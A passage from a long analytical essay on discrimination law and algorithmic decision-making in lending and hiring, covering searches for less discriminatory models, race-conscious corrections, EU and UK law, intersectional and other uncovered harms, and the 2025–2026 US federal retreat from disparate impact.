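*n*A and *n*B are the sizes of the groups, *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of good payers and non-payers, and *p*A and *p*B are the base rates. The earlier lender had 100 applicants in each group and base rates of 60% and 40%. With *w* = 1, *U*\* is 1 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, which corresponds to 90% accuracy. The lender approved 75 of the 100 good payers and 25 of the 100 non-payers, so its accuracy was 75% and its *U* was 0.5. Because this is below *U*\*, the lender could not attribute its 20-point gap to the base rates alone.

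The formula assumes that whoever picks the applicants already knows who will repay, so it does not show that the lender could build a better model from the information on its application forms.

Finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But Laufer and colleagues prove that a company with full information about the population could efficiently find a model that comes very close. If the law requires an alternative to be noticeably better, the difficulty of finding the best one is a weak excuse.

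Their experiments with real data had mixed results. They repeatedly picked the model with the smallest gap from up to 100 candidates and tested it on fresh records. On an income dataset, the chosen model's gap was smaller than the average candidate's by 4.5 percentage points for one type of model and by 0.6 to 1.7 points for the others. On a small German credit dataset, where the gap was already small, choosing this way made no significant difference. The chosen model often did not have the smallest gap on the fresh records. A company may therefore have searched in good faith even if a model it tested and rejected turned out to be fairer.

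Proving that no alternative exists is harder still. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) turns this claim into a hypothesis that an expert can test statistically. It uses a strict definition of an alternative, which requires the new model to be at least as accurate for each group. With few records, the test could easily miss a real alternative, so a company should not treat a negative result as proof that none exists.

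### When to stop searching

Critics of a duty to search worry that it would never end. Hays and colleagues propose a rule for stopping:

1. The lender decides what it costs to train another model and how much a smaller gap is worth. Dividing the cost by the value gives γ, the smallest expected improvement that justifies another attempt.
2. It trains models one at a time with the same random procedure, keeps those that are accurate enough, and notes the smallest gap so far, *u*.
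3. After *t* models, it calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next one will have a smaller gap: *q* = 1 − [1 + (*t* − 1)/δ]^(−1/(*t* − 1)). Here δ is the risk of error that it accepts, such as 5%.
4. It multiplies *q* by *u*, because a gap of *u* cannot shrink by more than *u*.
5. It stops once *uq* is below γ.

Suppose the smallest gap stays at 10 points, and the lender will train another model only if the expected improvement is at least 0.1 points. After 61 models, *q* is 11%, so the expected improvement from the next model could still be as much as 1.1 points. The lender can stop after 985 models. If it can assume that models with very small gaps are no more common than those with slightly larger ones, the expected improvement is at most half as large, and it can stop after about 450.

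This rule is cautious. In tests on lending, employment and mortgage data, the true benefit of another model had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, but the rule often required tens more models than necessary, and sometimes many more. Each model cost about $0.00004 to train, but the samples had only 3,000 records. Lenders may have millions, which makes training more expensive and probably reduces the variation between models.

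The lender still has to decide how much a smaller gap is worth, and the law sets no figure. A court could infer a limit on the lender's valuation from when it stopped training models. If a model costs $10 to train and the lender stops when another would be expected to cut the gap by half a point, it has valued a one-point reduction at no more than $20.

The rule also applies only to the procedure that the lender chose to repeat. A thousand random restarts do not show what would happen if the lender changed the target variable or collected rent payment histories.

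### What lenders do in practice

Most lenders search much less thoroughly than this. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, suppliers and regulators in American finance. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair lending law described a team dedicated to preventing discrimination. When these teams found a disparity, they usually relied on "drop-one" analysis, removing one input at a time and retraining the model. A few lenders trained thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the best.

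Drop-one analysis fails when inputs overlap, as the postcode and nearest bank branch did in the earlier example. Several interviewees said the method no longer works for complex models.

Even when a team finds an alternative, business managers can reject it. Some lenders accept no loss of performance. One supplier complained that lenders let a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, yet treat a smaller loss as unacceptable when it would reduce a disparity. At another institution, staff considered a model low-risk if its predictions matched each group's past default rate, a check that would miss any bias in the past records.

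Many lenders keep information about race away from the people who build models, for fear of disparate treatment. One engineer described developers who were told to change a model but were not allowed to see the analysis of what was wrong with it. Another institution gave its developers an automatic bias estimate but limited how often they could use it, so that they could not work out the demographic data by running repeated tests.

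Interviewees said they worried more about regulators' examinations than about lawsuits. The interviews took place before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its credit rules, so lenders may now put less effort into searching for less discriminatory alternatives. The sample also included no small lenders or state regulators.

### Two Supreme Court rulings on race-conscious corrections

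The lenders' fear has some basis, but how much depends on how they use the information. A company can use race to test a finished model, to choose among models that don't have race as an input, to adjust a model during training, or to set a different threshold for each group. Two Supreme Court rulings dominate the debate about which of these uses are disparate treatment.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because nearly everyone who would have been promoted was white and the city feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this was disparate treatment of the successful candidates. Before taking such a step, an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But the Court accepted that, before using a test, an employer may consider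 how to design it to be fair to people of every race.

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court struck down admissions policies at Harvard and the University of North Carolina under which race decided the outcome for some applicants. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, by Black and colleagues, argues that the ruling does not directly affect private employers and lenders because the Court decided it under the Constitution. This seems too confident, because Harvard is private and the Court applied the constitutional standard to it through a civil rights statute that covers federally funded bodies. Justice Gorsuch pointed out in a separate opinion that Title VII's wording is very similar to that statute's.

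### Testing and choosing among models

Testing is the safest use of protected traits because it does not change anyone's result. An employer could hardly gather the evidence *Ricci* requires without comparing results by race. The majority in the admissions case was troubled by universities that monitored the racial make-up of a class while still selecting it, but a lender that tests a model on past applicants is not doing this.

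Choosing among finished models is probably lawful too, though the argument is less secure. Black and colleagues, including the legal scholar Kim, stress that no applicant's own race affects the decision about them. They add that nobody can expect a lender to use one particular model when others are just as good.

Only the point about expectations distinguishes the search for less discriminatory alternatives from *Ricci*. New Haven did not sort individuals by race either, since it discarded everyone's results. It lost largely because the firefighters had already taken the exam, and some had spent a lot of time and money preparing. A lender would therefore be wise to finish its search before it scores current applicants.

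A white applicant whom the old model would have approved could still object that the lender picked the new one because of its racial effects. Black and colleagues answer with the legal scholar Sonja Starr's distinction between goals and methods. The 2023 ruling restricts the use of race as a method of selecting people, but does not forbid an organisation from noticing a disparity and reducing it by neutral means. Several conservative justices have accepted similar reasoning about where to build a school.

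This answer works best for a model such as P, which is more accurate than the one it replaces. A lender that chose S would accept many more mistakes to make approval rates almost equal, and a court could easily see that as racial balancing.

### Adjusting a model during training

A developer can also train a model to minimise its error plus a penalty for the gap between groups. The finished model does not receive race as an input, but race has influenced the weight of every input it does receive.

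Scholars disagree most about this use. Ho and Xiang warned in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) that courts would probably treat such methods as affirmative action, and that the university admissions cases forbade fixed numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. They saw a better legal basis in government contracting cases, which allow numerical remedies tied to an organisation's own past discrimination. The 2023 ruling strengthens their warning.

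Kim replies in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that many corrections are not preferences, because they remove an unfair disadvantage that the model would otherwise create. In the hiring model trained on managers' scores, for example, a developer might correct the labels to restore points that the managers wrongly withheld from women. Men would then lose only an advantage they should never have had. But if the scores were accurate and the developer still adjusted the model to bring men's and women's selection rates closer, men could fairly call that a preference. A court would need evidence from outside the training data to tell whether the scores were accurate.

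A correction can treat people differently by group even when it leaves nobody worse off. In the earlier example of job changes, a model that knew each applicant's group would refuse the same people in group A as the single formula did, and approve everyone in group B. It would therefore refuse a member of group A who had changed jobs and approve a member of group B with an identical file. If the groups are racial, this is explicit classification by race, and *Manhart* suggests that accuracy would not excuse it.

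### Different thresholds for different groups

Separate thresholds are the hardest use of protected traits to defend. If a lender approves applicants from racial group A up to a 10% risk of default and those from group B up to 12%, an applicant with an 11% risk will be approved only if he belongs to group B. His race decides the outcome, as it did for some applicants to Harvard.

Since 1991, Title VII has explicitly forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

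Supporters of separate thresholds can answer that a score may overstate one group's risk. If everyone in group B with a score of 12% has a 10% risk, the two thresholds hold both groups to the same standard. This is a good statistical argument, but Title VII's ban has no exception for it. An employer in this position would do better to replace the faulty inputs or labels.

### Preserving or transforming inequality in Europe

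European scholars have asked whether a company should aim to reproduce existing patterns. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divide fairness measures into two kinds. A model that predicts its labels perfectly always satisfies a "bias preserving" measure, such as equal error rates, but may fail a "bias transforming" measure, such as equal selection rates.

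The hiring model made no errors for either sex when measured against the managers' scores, so its error rates were equal even though it selected men and women at different rates.

Wachter and her co-authors argue that EU equality law aims to change unequal conditions as well as prevent new discrimination. They therefore recommend bias-transforming measures, and say a company that uses a bias-preserving one may have to justify the inequality it carries forward. This is a useful warning about prejudiced labels, but it is less persuasive when the labels are accurate, because a lender that equalises approval rates may then lend to people who cannot repay. EU law also lets a company justify indirect discrimination, so it does not require equal outcomes.

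A company that adjusts outcomes to favour a disadvantaged group may exceed the legal limits on such measures, which are called positive action in Europe. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because the employer could still consider reasons to choose a particular man. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a preference for less qualified candidates. A lower pass mark for women, applied automatically by software, would probably be unlawful under all three decisions.

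British employers may use a protected characteristic to choose between equally qualified candidates, within limits. In 2019, an employment tribunal found that Cheshire Police had exceeded those limits by treating all 127 candidates who passed an interview as equally qualified, then favouring those with certain protected characteristics. An employer that treated every model score above 60 as equal and then selected by sex would risk a similar finding.

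Choosing among models that do not use the trait is easier to reconcile with these cases, because the employer applies the same criteria to everyone.

### Sensitive data under the EU's AI Act

In Europe, data protection law is a further obstacle because it restricts companies' use of information about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, was not enough. They had to restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards.

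The 2026 amendments widened this permission. The European Commission had proposed extending it to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, according to a Council of the EU document. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended a narrow scope, strong safeguards and a strict necessity test, the National Law Review reports. The EU published the final regulation on 24 July, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026).

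The amendments took effect three days later. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes an extended legal basis for using sensitive data when "strictly necessary" to detect and mitigate bias, so the final text kept the stricter test. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the extension covers "certain" bias-detection processing, which is narrower than a general licence to collect such data. The permission now has its own article, Article 4a. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that it is one of only two exceptions to the rule that the Act leaves general data protection law unchanged.

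Sex and age are not in the specially protected categories, so companies can test for those disparities under the ordinary data protection rules.

A bank could rely on Article 4a to use data on ethnicity to discover that its model overestimates the risk of Roma applicants, and then correct the faulty input for everyone. Article 4a does not permit the bank to favour a group, so if it gave Roma applicants a more lenient threshold instead, it would still have to satisfy the rules on positive action.

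## Harms that fit no category well

To correct a model, a company has to know which group the model harms and in which decision. Sometimes the company tests for the wrong group, and sometimes the harm occurs without anyone being refused anything.

### Combined traits

A company that tests separately for sex and race disparities can overlook one that affects only Black women. Suppose a hiring model screens 100 people from each of four groups and selects 50 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 35 Black women.

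| Group | Selected | Comparison group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 85 of 200 (42.5%) | Men, 50% | 0.85 |
| Black applicants | 85 of 200 (42.5%) | White applicants, 50% | 0.85 |
| Black women | 35 of 100 (35%) | Everyone else, 50% | 0.70 |

The selection rates for women and for Black applicants both meet the four-fifths rule, and neither gap is statistically significant (*z* = 1.5). But the rate for Black women falls short of the rule, and their gap is significant (*z* = 2.6). An auditor can find this disparity by checking combinations of traits, but the groups soon become too small to test reliably. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 1,000 applicants would average only 25 per combination.

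American courts have disagreed about claims that combine race and sex. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), Black women challenged seniority-based layoffs at a company that had hired no Black women before 1964. A federal court in Missouri refused to let them combine the two grounds. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), an appeals court accepted that an employer can discriminate against Black women even if it treats Black men and white women fairly. Many courts have since followed *Jefferies*. But under 1979 federal guidance on the four-fifths rule, employers did not have to compare subgroups such as Black women.

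The EU's Court of Justice has been less receptive to such claims. In *Parris* (2016), an Irish pension scheme paid a survivor's pension only if the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before the employee turned 60. Irish law did not recognise civil partnerships until Mr Parris was over 60, so a gay man of his age could not have qualified. Weerts and colleagues report that the court found no combined discrimination based on age and sexual orientation because he could not prove discrimination on either ground separately.

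Section 14 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 would allow claims of direct discrimination based on two characteristics together, but no government has brought it into force. The section would not require claimants to prove discrimination on each ground separately, although Krupiy (2024), in *The Need to Update the Equality Act 2010*, objects that it would. In April 2025 the government still intended to bring section 14 into force, according to Lewis Silkin's *call for evidence on equality law changes* (2025). An October 2026 update to the UK Government's *Equality law call for evidence* promises guidance on how the law protects against combined discrimination but does not mention bringing the section into force.

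Section 14 is not in force, and even if it were, it would not cover an indirect effect of the hiring model on Black women. Both the law and the way bias is measured therefore leave a gap, although American employers could close much of it by testing combinations of characteristics, such as race and sex.

### Disability and individual needs

Suppose a hiring test gives everyone 30 minutes to answer 40 questions. Half of the disabled applicants pass, and so do half of the others, so the impact ratio is 1. One applicant who fails is partially sighted and uses a screen reader. He answers accurately but needs 45 minutes. The group's pass rate doesn't show his disadvantage because the time limit makes no difference to many other disabled applicants, such as wheelchair users.

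Under the Equality Act 2010, an employer whose practice puts a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage must take reasonable steps to avoid that disadvantage, and cannot charge the person for them. Failing to take these steps is itself a form of discrimination. American and EU law impose similar duties of "reasonable accommodation", with exceptions for excessive burdens. The employer may therefore have to give this applicant 15 more minutes, even if it can justify the time limit for everyone else.

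Applicants with different disabilities may need different adjustments to a video interview. Some interview software tracks facial expressions and eye movements. For an applicant with facial paralysis, the employer might have to switch off the automated score and ask a person to assess the answers, because extra time would not help. A deaf applicant might need captions. Retraining the model to equalise average scores could leave both applicants with the same difficulties as before.

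The gap here is mainly in the measurement, because the law already covers individual needs through the duty to make adjustments. But an applicant who does not know that the software scores eye movements will not know to ask for an adjustment, and an employer who could not reasonably have known about the disability may escape liability.

### Groups that a model invents

A lender's model might find that people who use a certain web browser repay less often. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that browser type is not a protected characteristic, so discrimination law normally lets the lender refuse loans to these people, and likewise to owners of Android phones.

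In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, Wachter (2022) wants the law to protect groups that fit no legal category well. She cites Dutch insurers that charged more for flats with numbers such as 4A, and reports that job applicants did better if they applied through Chrome instead of a default browser. Other groups have no everyday name, such as people a model groups together because their mouse movements are similar.

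She concedes that these groups fail the usual tests for protection. Browser users have no history of oppression and little shared identity, and a lender need not think them inferior. Her argument for protecting them is roughly this:

1. Discrimination law aims to give people access to jobs, loans, housing and education, so that they can pursue their goals.
2. People can plan for these things only if the criteria are stable, transparent, ethically acceptable and connected with the decision in some proven or at least intuitive way.
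3. A model's criteria often fail these conditions. They may be secret or vague, change over time, depend on involuntary behaviour, or correspond to no concept that people use.
4. Such a criterion is in practice as far beyond a person's control as an inborn trait. Wachter calls this "artificial immutability".
5. The resulting harm is the same as the one the law already tries to prevent, so the law should cover it.

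She would also require organisations to show in advance that their data are an acceptable basis for the decision, that the inferences are relevant and that the method is reliable.

One objection is that immutability is a poor guide to what the law should protect. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, note that universities may select for talent, which people cannot choose, and that the law protects religion, which they can change. Wachter replies that artificial immutability shows only that people lack control over a criterion, not whether using it is justified. This answers the objection but makes the theory very broad. Applicants seldom know how a complex model weighs their data, so almost any input could count as artificially immutable.

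The browser example also fits the theory badly, because anyone who knows about the rule can switch browsers. A right to an explanation might be enough there. It would help less for an applicant whose eye movements count against her, since knowing about the software would not let her control them. Wachter's argument is stronger for involuntary signals like these.

Krupiy agrees that British law leaves gaps but doubts that a criterion affects all members of a group alike. Lenddo's software gave lower credit scores to people who wrote one-word subject lines. Krupiy suggests that this criterion could disadvantage a woman with many children more than a woman with none, and a father of four about as much as some mothers.

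Krupiy also argues that British law would often not cover a model that penalised people for their shoe size, because men's and women's sizes overlap. This underestimates how much the law on indirect discrimination covers. Men's and women's heights overlap too, yet the minimum height for police officers was indirect discrimination.

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius prefer a law that lists protected grounds as examples, leaves the list open and allows any reasonable justification for unequal treatment. The lender would have to explain why browser type mattered, and would need stronger reasons for a criterion that resembled race or sex. They accept that this would give companies less certainty and warn that a completely open list could burden courts with trivial cases. Their proposal seems more practical than Wachter's because a claimant would not have to show that browser type is like an inborn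 trait. Existing clauses of this kind have limited reach. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, applies only in connection with another Convention right.

The main gap is in the law, but measurement is also difficult because an auditor cannot compare selection rates for a group that nobody has identified.

### Worse service without a refusal

*Gender Shades* found large differences in accuracy, but an inaccurate product does not always deprive anyone of a job or a loan. Suppose a telephone company's voice assistant mishears 5% of the words spoken by most callers and 15% of those spoken by callers with Nigerian accents. Everyone eventually gets an answer, but the callers with Nigerian accents spend twice as long on the phone.

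The company can easily measure this gap. Under British law, the callers could claim indirect race discrimination, because the Equality Act 2010 covers practices that put a group at "a particular disadvantage", even without a refusal. EU law also covers race discrimination in services. Under either law, the company could try to justify the assistant, perhaps by showing that no better product was available at a reasonable price.

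*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* argues that non-discrimination law barely addresses incorrect predictions. That is true of isolated mistakes, but it seems too pessimistic about errors concentrated in one ethnic group. A caller with a strong Liverpool accent would have a much weaker claim than members of such a group, however often a voice assistant misheard her, because regional accents are not protected.

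American law offers less protection. The federal ban on race discrimination in public accommodations covers places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, but does not clearly cover a telephone helpline. Another federal statute protects the right to make contracts regardless of race, but requires intentional discrimination. A claim is easier if the same kind of error keeps someone from working, for instance if a delivery app locks out a courier because it fails to recognise his face.

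### Demeaning output and harassment

Suppose an employer's writing assistant repeatedly labels a Black employee's dialect as uneducated. He keeps his job and pay, so the harm is representational rather than allocative, but it could still be harassment.

Under the Equality Act 2010, harassment is unwanted conduct related to a protected characteristic that has the purpose or effect of violating someone's dignity or creating a hostile, degrading or offensive environment. The employee need not compare himself with anyone or prove a bad motive. A tribunal would consider his perception, the circumstances and whether it was reasonable for the conduct to have that effect. The EU's race directive requires both a violation of dignity and a hostile environment. American employment law generally requires conduct severe or pervasive enough to change working conditions, so a single insulting answer would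 rarely be enough.

The employee must also show that somebody is responsible. The British definition requires a person who "engages in unwanted conduct", and software is not a person. He could argue that the employer engaged in the conduct by running the assistant, especially if the employer kept running it after he complained. The case is simpler if a colleague uses an image generator to make a degrading picture of him, because the colleague is then the harasser.

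Harassment law fits less well when the output is not about anyone in particular. If an image search for "CEO" shows almost only men, an individual woman would struggle to show that this violated her dignity or created a hostile environment for her. Selection rates and error rates do not measure stereotyping either. Lawmakers may have good reason to leave part of the legal gap open, since a ban on stereotyped content would restrict a lot of ordinary speech.

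### Many employers with similar models

Suppose ten employers use the same model, which accepts 70% of group A and 60% of group B. Each employer has an impact ratio of 0.86 and passes the four-fifths rule. But the model gives an applicant the same answer every time, so all ten employers reject the same 40% of group B. If the employers made independent decisions at the same rates, about one person in 10,000 from group B would be rejected by all ten (0.4¹⁰). The study of pymetrics found that real employers fall between these extremes.

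Suppose ten employers use the same supplier's hiring model and all reject the same applicant. The applicant can sue each employer over its own decision, but no employer caused the other nine rejections. A claim against the supplier, like the one against Workday, comes closer to covering all ten. But there is no single supplier to sue if the employers bought from ten different suppliers whose models make the same mistakes because they were trained on similar data. If the people whom every employer rejects have no protected trait in common, discrimination law may not help them.

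The law and the usual measurements both miss this problem because they are applied to one organisation at a time. An auditor would need to follow the same applicants across many employers to detect it.

### Disparities that the law accepts

The opposite problem arises when a measure flags a lawful gap. Philadelphia's transit police required applicants to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. About 12% of women and almost 60% of men passed, an impact ratio of roughly 0.2. In *Lanning v. SEPTA*, an appeals court first asked whether the cut-off reflected the minimum fitness needed for the job. In 2002 it accepted the test, after evidence that people who passed were far more likely to meet the physical standards of police work.

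Tests that change only the protected trait can also flag lawful treatment, because they do not take account of the reason for a difference. If an employer gives disabled applicants extra time, changing an applicant's recorded disability may change the result. But the Equality Act 2010 allows employers to treat disabled people more favourably, and the extra time may be a required adjustment. The tests would also flag differences by age that an employer can justify.

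Sometimes a tribunal changes the legal category of a rule so that the rule can be justified. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a Dutch rule that barred sexually active gay men from giving blood because of the risk of HIV. Dutch law had no public health exception for direct discrimination. The Dutch equal treatment commission decided that the rule was based on sexual behaviour and was therefore indirect discrimination, which the blood bank could justify. A developer who tested a model with the same rule would find the same disparity under either classification.

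## Which categories regulators and statutes recognise

A disparity has legal consequences only if someone can and will act on it. At the end of 2026, American federal agencies still pursue cases of disparate treatment but have largely abandoned disparate impact, while private claimants and several states continue to use both. The EU and Britain still recognise both direct and indirect discrimination, and also impose duties that apply before anyone complains.

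### The federal withdrawal from disparate impact

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. It directs agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, as the National Consumer Law Center explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The order's stated objection is that the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes, according to a Justice Department press release.

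That overstates how hard the presumption is to rebut. Philadelphia's transit police, for example, successfully defended their running test.

An executive order can change what agencies enforce, though it cannot amend a statute. The office of Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House workforce committee, cites September 2025 reports that the EEOC would end investigations of complaints alleging only disparate impact.

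In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The Office of Legal Counsel defends the change by arguing that Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII but never into Title VI. The Supreme Court had already held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue under such regulations, so only agencies could enforce them. If a police force used a Justice Department grant to buy the patrol software in the earlier simulation, which sends every patrol to one district, the department could no longer use these regulations to challenge the effect on that district's residents without evidence of intent to discriminate.

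The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation. Repeal would remove HUD's rules for proving and defending against disparate impact claims, but people could still bring them because the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the Fair Housing Act allows them.

| Field | Federal change | Private disparate impact claims |
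|---|---|---|
| Employment | EEOC stops investigating (reported September 2025); Office of Legal Counsel opinion (June 2026) | Continue under Title VII and the age statute |
| Housing and mortgages | HUD proposes to repeal its regulation (January 2026) | Continue under the Fair Housing Act |
| Other credit | Bureau removes the "effects test" (July 2026) | Possible under federal law only if a court rejects the bureau's reading |
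| Federally funded programmes | Justice Department amends its Title VI regulations (December 2025) | Unavailable since 2001 |

### The new credit rule

From 1977, the federal credit regulation stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs*. Under this test, a lender could break the law unintentionally, unless its practice met a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Since 21 July 2026, the regulation has stated instead that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies".

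The bureau's official commentary still forbids some uses of proxies. A neutral criterion is unlawful if a lender designs or applies it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected trait. This covers old-fashioned redlining and masking, but not the lending model that refused low earners in the south of the city, because nobody chose the postcode to exclude group B.

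The bureau argues that the new rule follows the statute's wording. NCLC replies that the old reading had fifty years of consistent support. Congressional committees endorsed the effects test in their reports, federal agencies jointly confirmed it in 1994, and Congress amended the statute several times without removing the test.

The history supports NCLC's position, but the credit statute's wording is a problem for it. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court looked for statutory language that refers to the consequences of an action as well as the intent behind it. Title VII has such language, forbidding employers to "adversely affect" someone's status because of race, and so does the Fair Housing Act, which forbids making a home "unavailable". The credit statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and has no similar phrase about effects. A court will have to decide the question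 for itself, because federal judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes after *Loper Bright* (2024), so neither the new rule nor the old one would receive deference.

The bureau also narrowed the regulation's ban on discouraging applicants in two ways that matter for models. The ban used to cover acts or practices that would discourage a reasonable person from applying for credit because of a protected trait. It now covers only statements, including images, that the lender knows or should know would lead people to expect a refusal or worse terms. The commentary adds that encouraging one group does not count as discouraging people outside the intended audience. If a platform shows a lender's best credit card mostly to white users, the Black users who never see it can no longer easily rely on this provision. NCLC, a consumer group, predicts more "digital redlining" as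 a result, though deliberate racial exclusion can still break other civil rights laws.

The second change bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. This removes one of the few ways a bank could openly use a protected trait to lend to people its ordinary model rejects.

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued before the rule took effect, and another suit followed in October. The Alliance argues that the rule contradicts the statute and that the bureau's acting director had no authority to issue it. It also argues that the bureau neglected the required cost analysis and did not properly answer comments. The bureau had received more than 60,000 comments and finalised the proposal almost unchanged. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues.

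Applicants for mortgages and home equity loans can rely on the Fair Housing Act, but applicants for car loans and credit cards may need state law. Every state except Mississippi has a statute on credit discrimination, though not all of these statutes cover disparate impact. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that the state's law may cover it. Under the federal rule, lenders must still give rejected applicants the reasons for the decision, which are often the only information applicants get about a model.

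### The argument of the Office of Legal Counsel

The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on Title VII on 9 June 2026, in answer to a question from the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race. It does not guarantee equal results, so a neutral law can be valid even if it affects one race more than another.
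2. The government may not require or pressure private employers to discriminate in ways that the Constitution forbids to the government itself.
3. Almost every job requirement affects some protected group more than others.
4. An employer that may be liable for effects alone will therefore examine racial outcomes and change its practices to even them out.
5. Changing a neutral practice in order to alter the racial balance is intentional discrimination against the people who lose by the change.
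6. Liability for effects alone therefore pressures employers to discriminate, and the EEOC's guidelines impose such liability.
7. Courts should prefer a reading of Title VII that avoids this conflict. Under that reading, disparate impact is only a method of detecting practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination.

The first premise is settled law. The Office supports the fourth with *Ricci*, the case about the firefighters' exam that New Haven discarded. It relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) for the last step. In that case, the Supreme Court limited a provision of the Voting Rights Act to cases that raise a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

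One objection to the sixth premise is that the guidelines do not make an employer liable for effects alone, because the employer can defend a test by showing that it is valid. The Office answers that validation is too burdensome to relieve the pressure on employers to seek racial balance. It counts 34 essential items of documentation for a study that correlates a test with job performance, and 19 for a study of whether the test's content matches the job. The argument therefore depends on how hard it is to justify a practice, since an employer that can easily defend a good test has little reason to abandon it for the sake of racial balance.

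*Griggs* is another difficulty, since the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power without finding that it intended to discriminate. The Office replies that the company's segregated jobs and the timing of its new test pointed to at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. That may be true of Duke Power, but the Court reasoned that Congress had aimed the statute at "the consequences of employment practices".

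### Three limits and what they would do to claims about models

The Office concludes that disparate impact is constitutional only with three limits, all of which must apply.

Under the opinion, the employer's defence must be easy to meet. A practice need only be a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose, and only an irrational or arbitrary practice would create liability. The opinion presumes that aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements are related to the job. That presumption is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, the case that founded the doctrine, in which the Supreme Court rejected a diploma requirement and two aptitude tests.

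Under this limit, the hiring model that copied managers' prejudiced scores would probably survive a legal challenge, because the scores are plausibly connected with job performance and the model reproduces them accurately. An applicant could win only by showing that using the scores was irrational.

The claimant must also prove that a particular practice caused the disparity, and must plausibly allege this from the start. The Office wants to protect employers from lawsuits over gaps that arose elsewhere, such as in schools. But an applicant who knows only that a program rejected her cannot easily supply facts to support that allegation before the employer hands over any data.

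Finally, the claimant must identify an alternative that is equally effective, taking cost and other burdens into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, she loses. Suppose an employer had the five models in the earlier lending table. Model P could qualify because it was more accurate than the current model and had a smaller gap. Model Q had a much smaller gap but could not qualify because it was slightly less accurate. Even P might fail if experts disagreed about the accuracy figures, as Upstart and its independent monitor did.

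Critics of this limit can point to the statute. Title VII ties the concept of an alternative practice to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, yet the Office cites *Wards Cove* for its requirement of equal effectiveness. The passage about cost helps the Office because it first appeared in a 1988 opinion, but only four justices joined that part of the opinion.

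The third limit also conflicts with the fifth premise of the argument. An employer that refuses an equally good model with a smaller racial gap risks liability. Yet if it adopts the model because the gap is smaller, it changes a neutral practice in order to alter the racial balance, which the Office calls intentional discrimination. A cautious employer could justify the switch by accuracy if the new model is more accurate, as P is, but not if the two models are equally accurate.

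The opinion does not address age discrimination, because age classifications do not receive the same constitutional scrutiny as racial ones. It therefore gives Workday little help against the nationwide collective in *Mobley v. Workday*, which concerns age. The Office accepts that statistics can support a claim that an employer has a pattern of intentional discrimination. It also insists that disparate impact protects majority groups, so a white or male applicant could challenge a language model that prefers Black or female names.

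### Kim and Johnson's reply

Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson responded to the opinion in November 2026. They argue that disparate impact "remains part of anti-discrimination law", according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026).

They reject the claim that the doctrine requires racial proportionality, which they say contradicts the statute. Title VII states that employers need not give preferences to correct an imbalance, and an employer with a large racial gap and a sound reason for its practice has not broken the law.

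Kim and Johnson also say the Office has no evidence that disparate impact forces employers to discriminate. This is the strongest part of their reply, because the fourth premise is a claim about what employers do. *Ricci* shows that one city reacted this way, but not how often employers do so, or how often they respond by dropping a requirement that was useless anyway. Many American lenders even keep information about race from the people who build their models.

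Kim and Johnson cite the express words of the 1991 statute and decades of Supreme Court decisions applying them. They think Congress had the power to enact the doctrine under both the Fourteenth Amendment and the Commerce Clause. The Office can answer that the Court has never decided the constitutional question. The majority in *Ricci* declined to resolve it, and Justice Scalia predicted that the Court would eventually have to.

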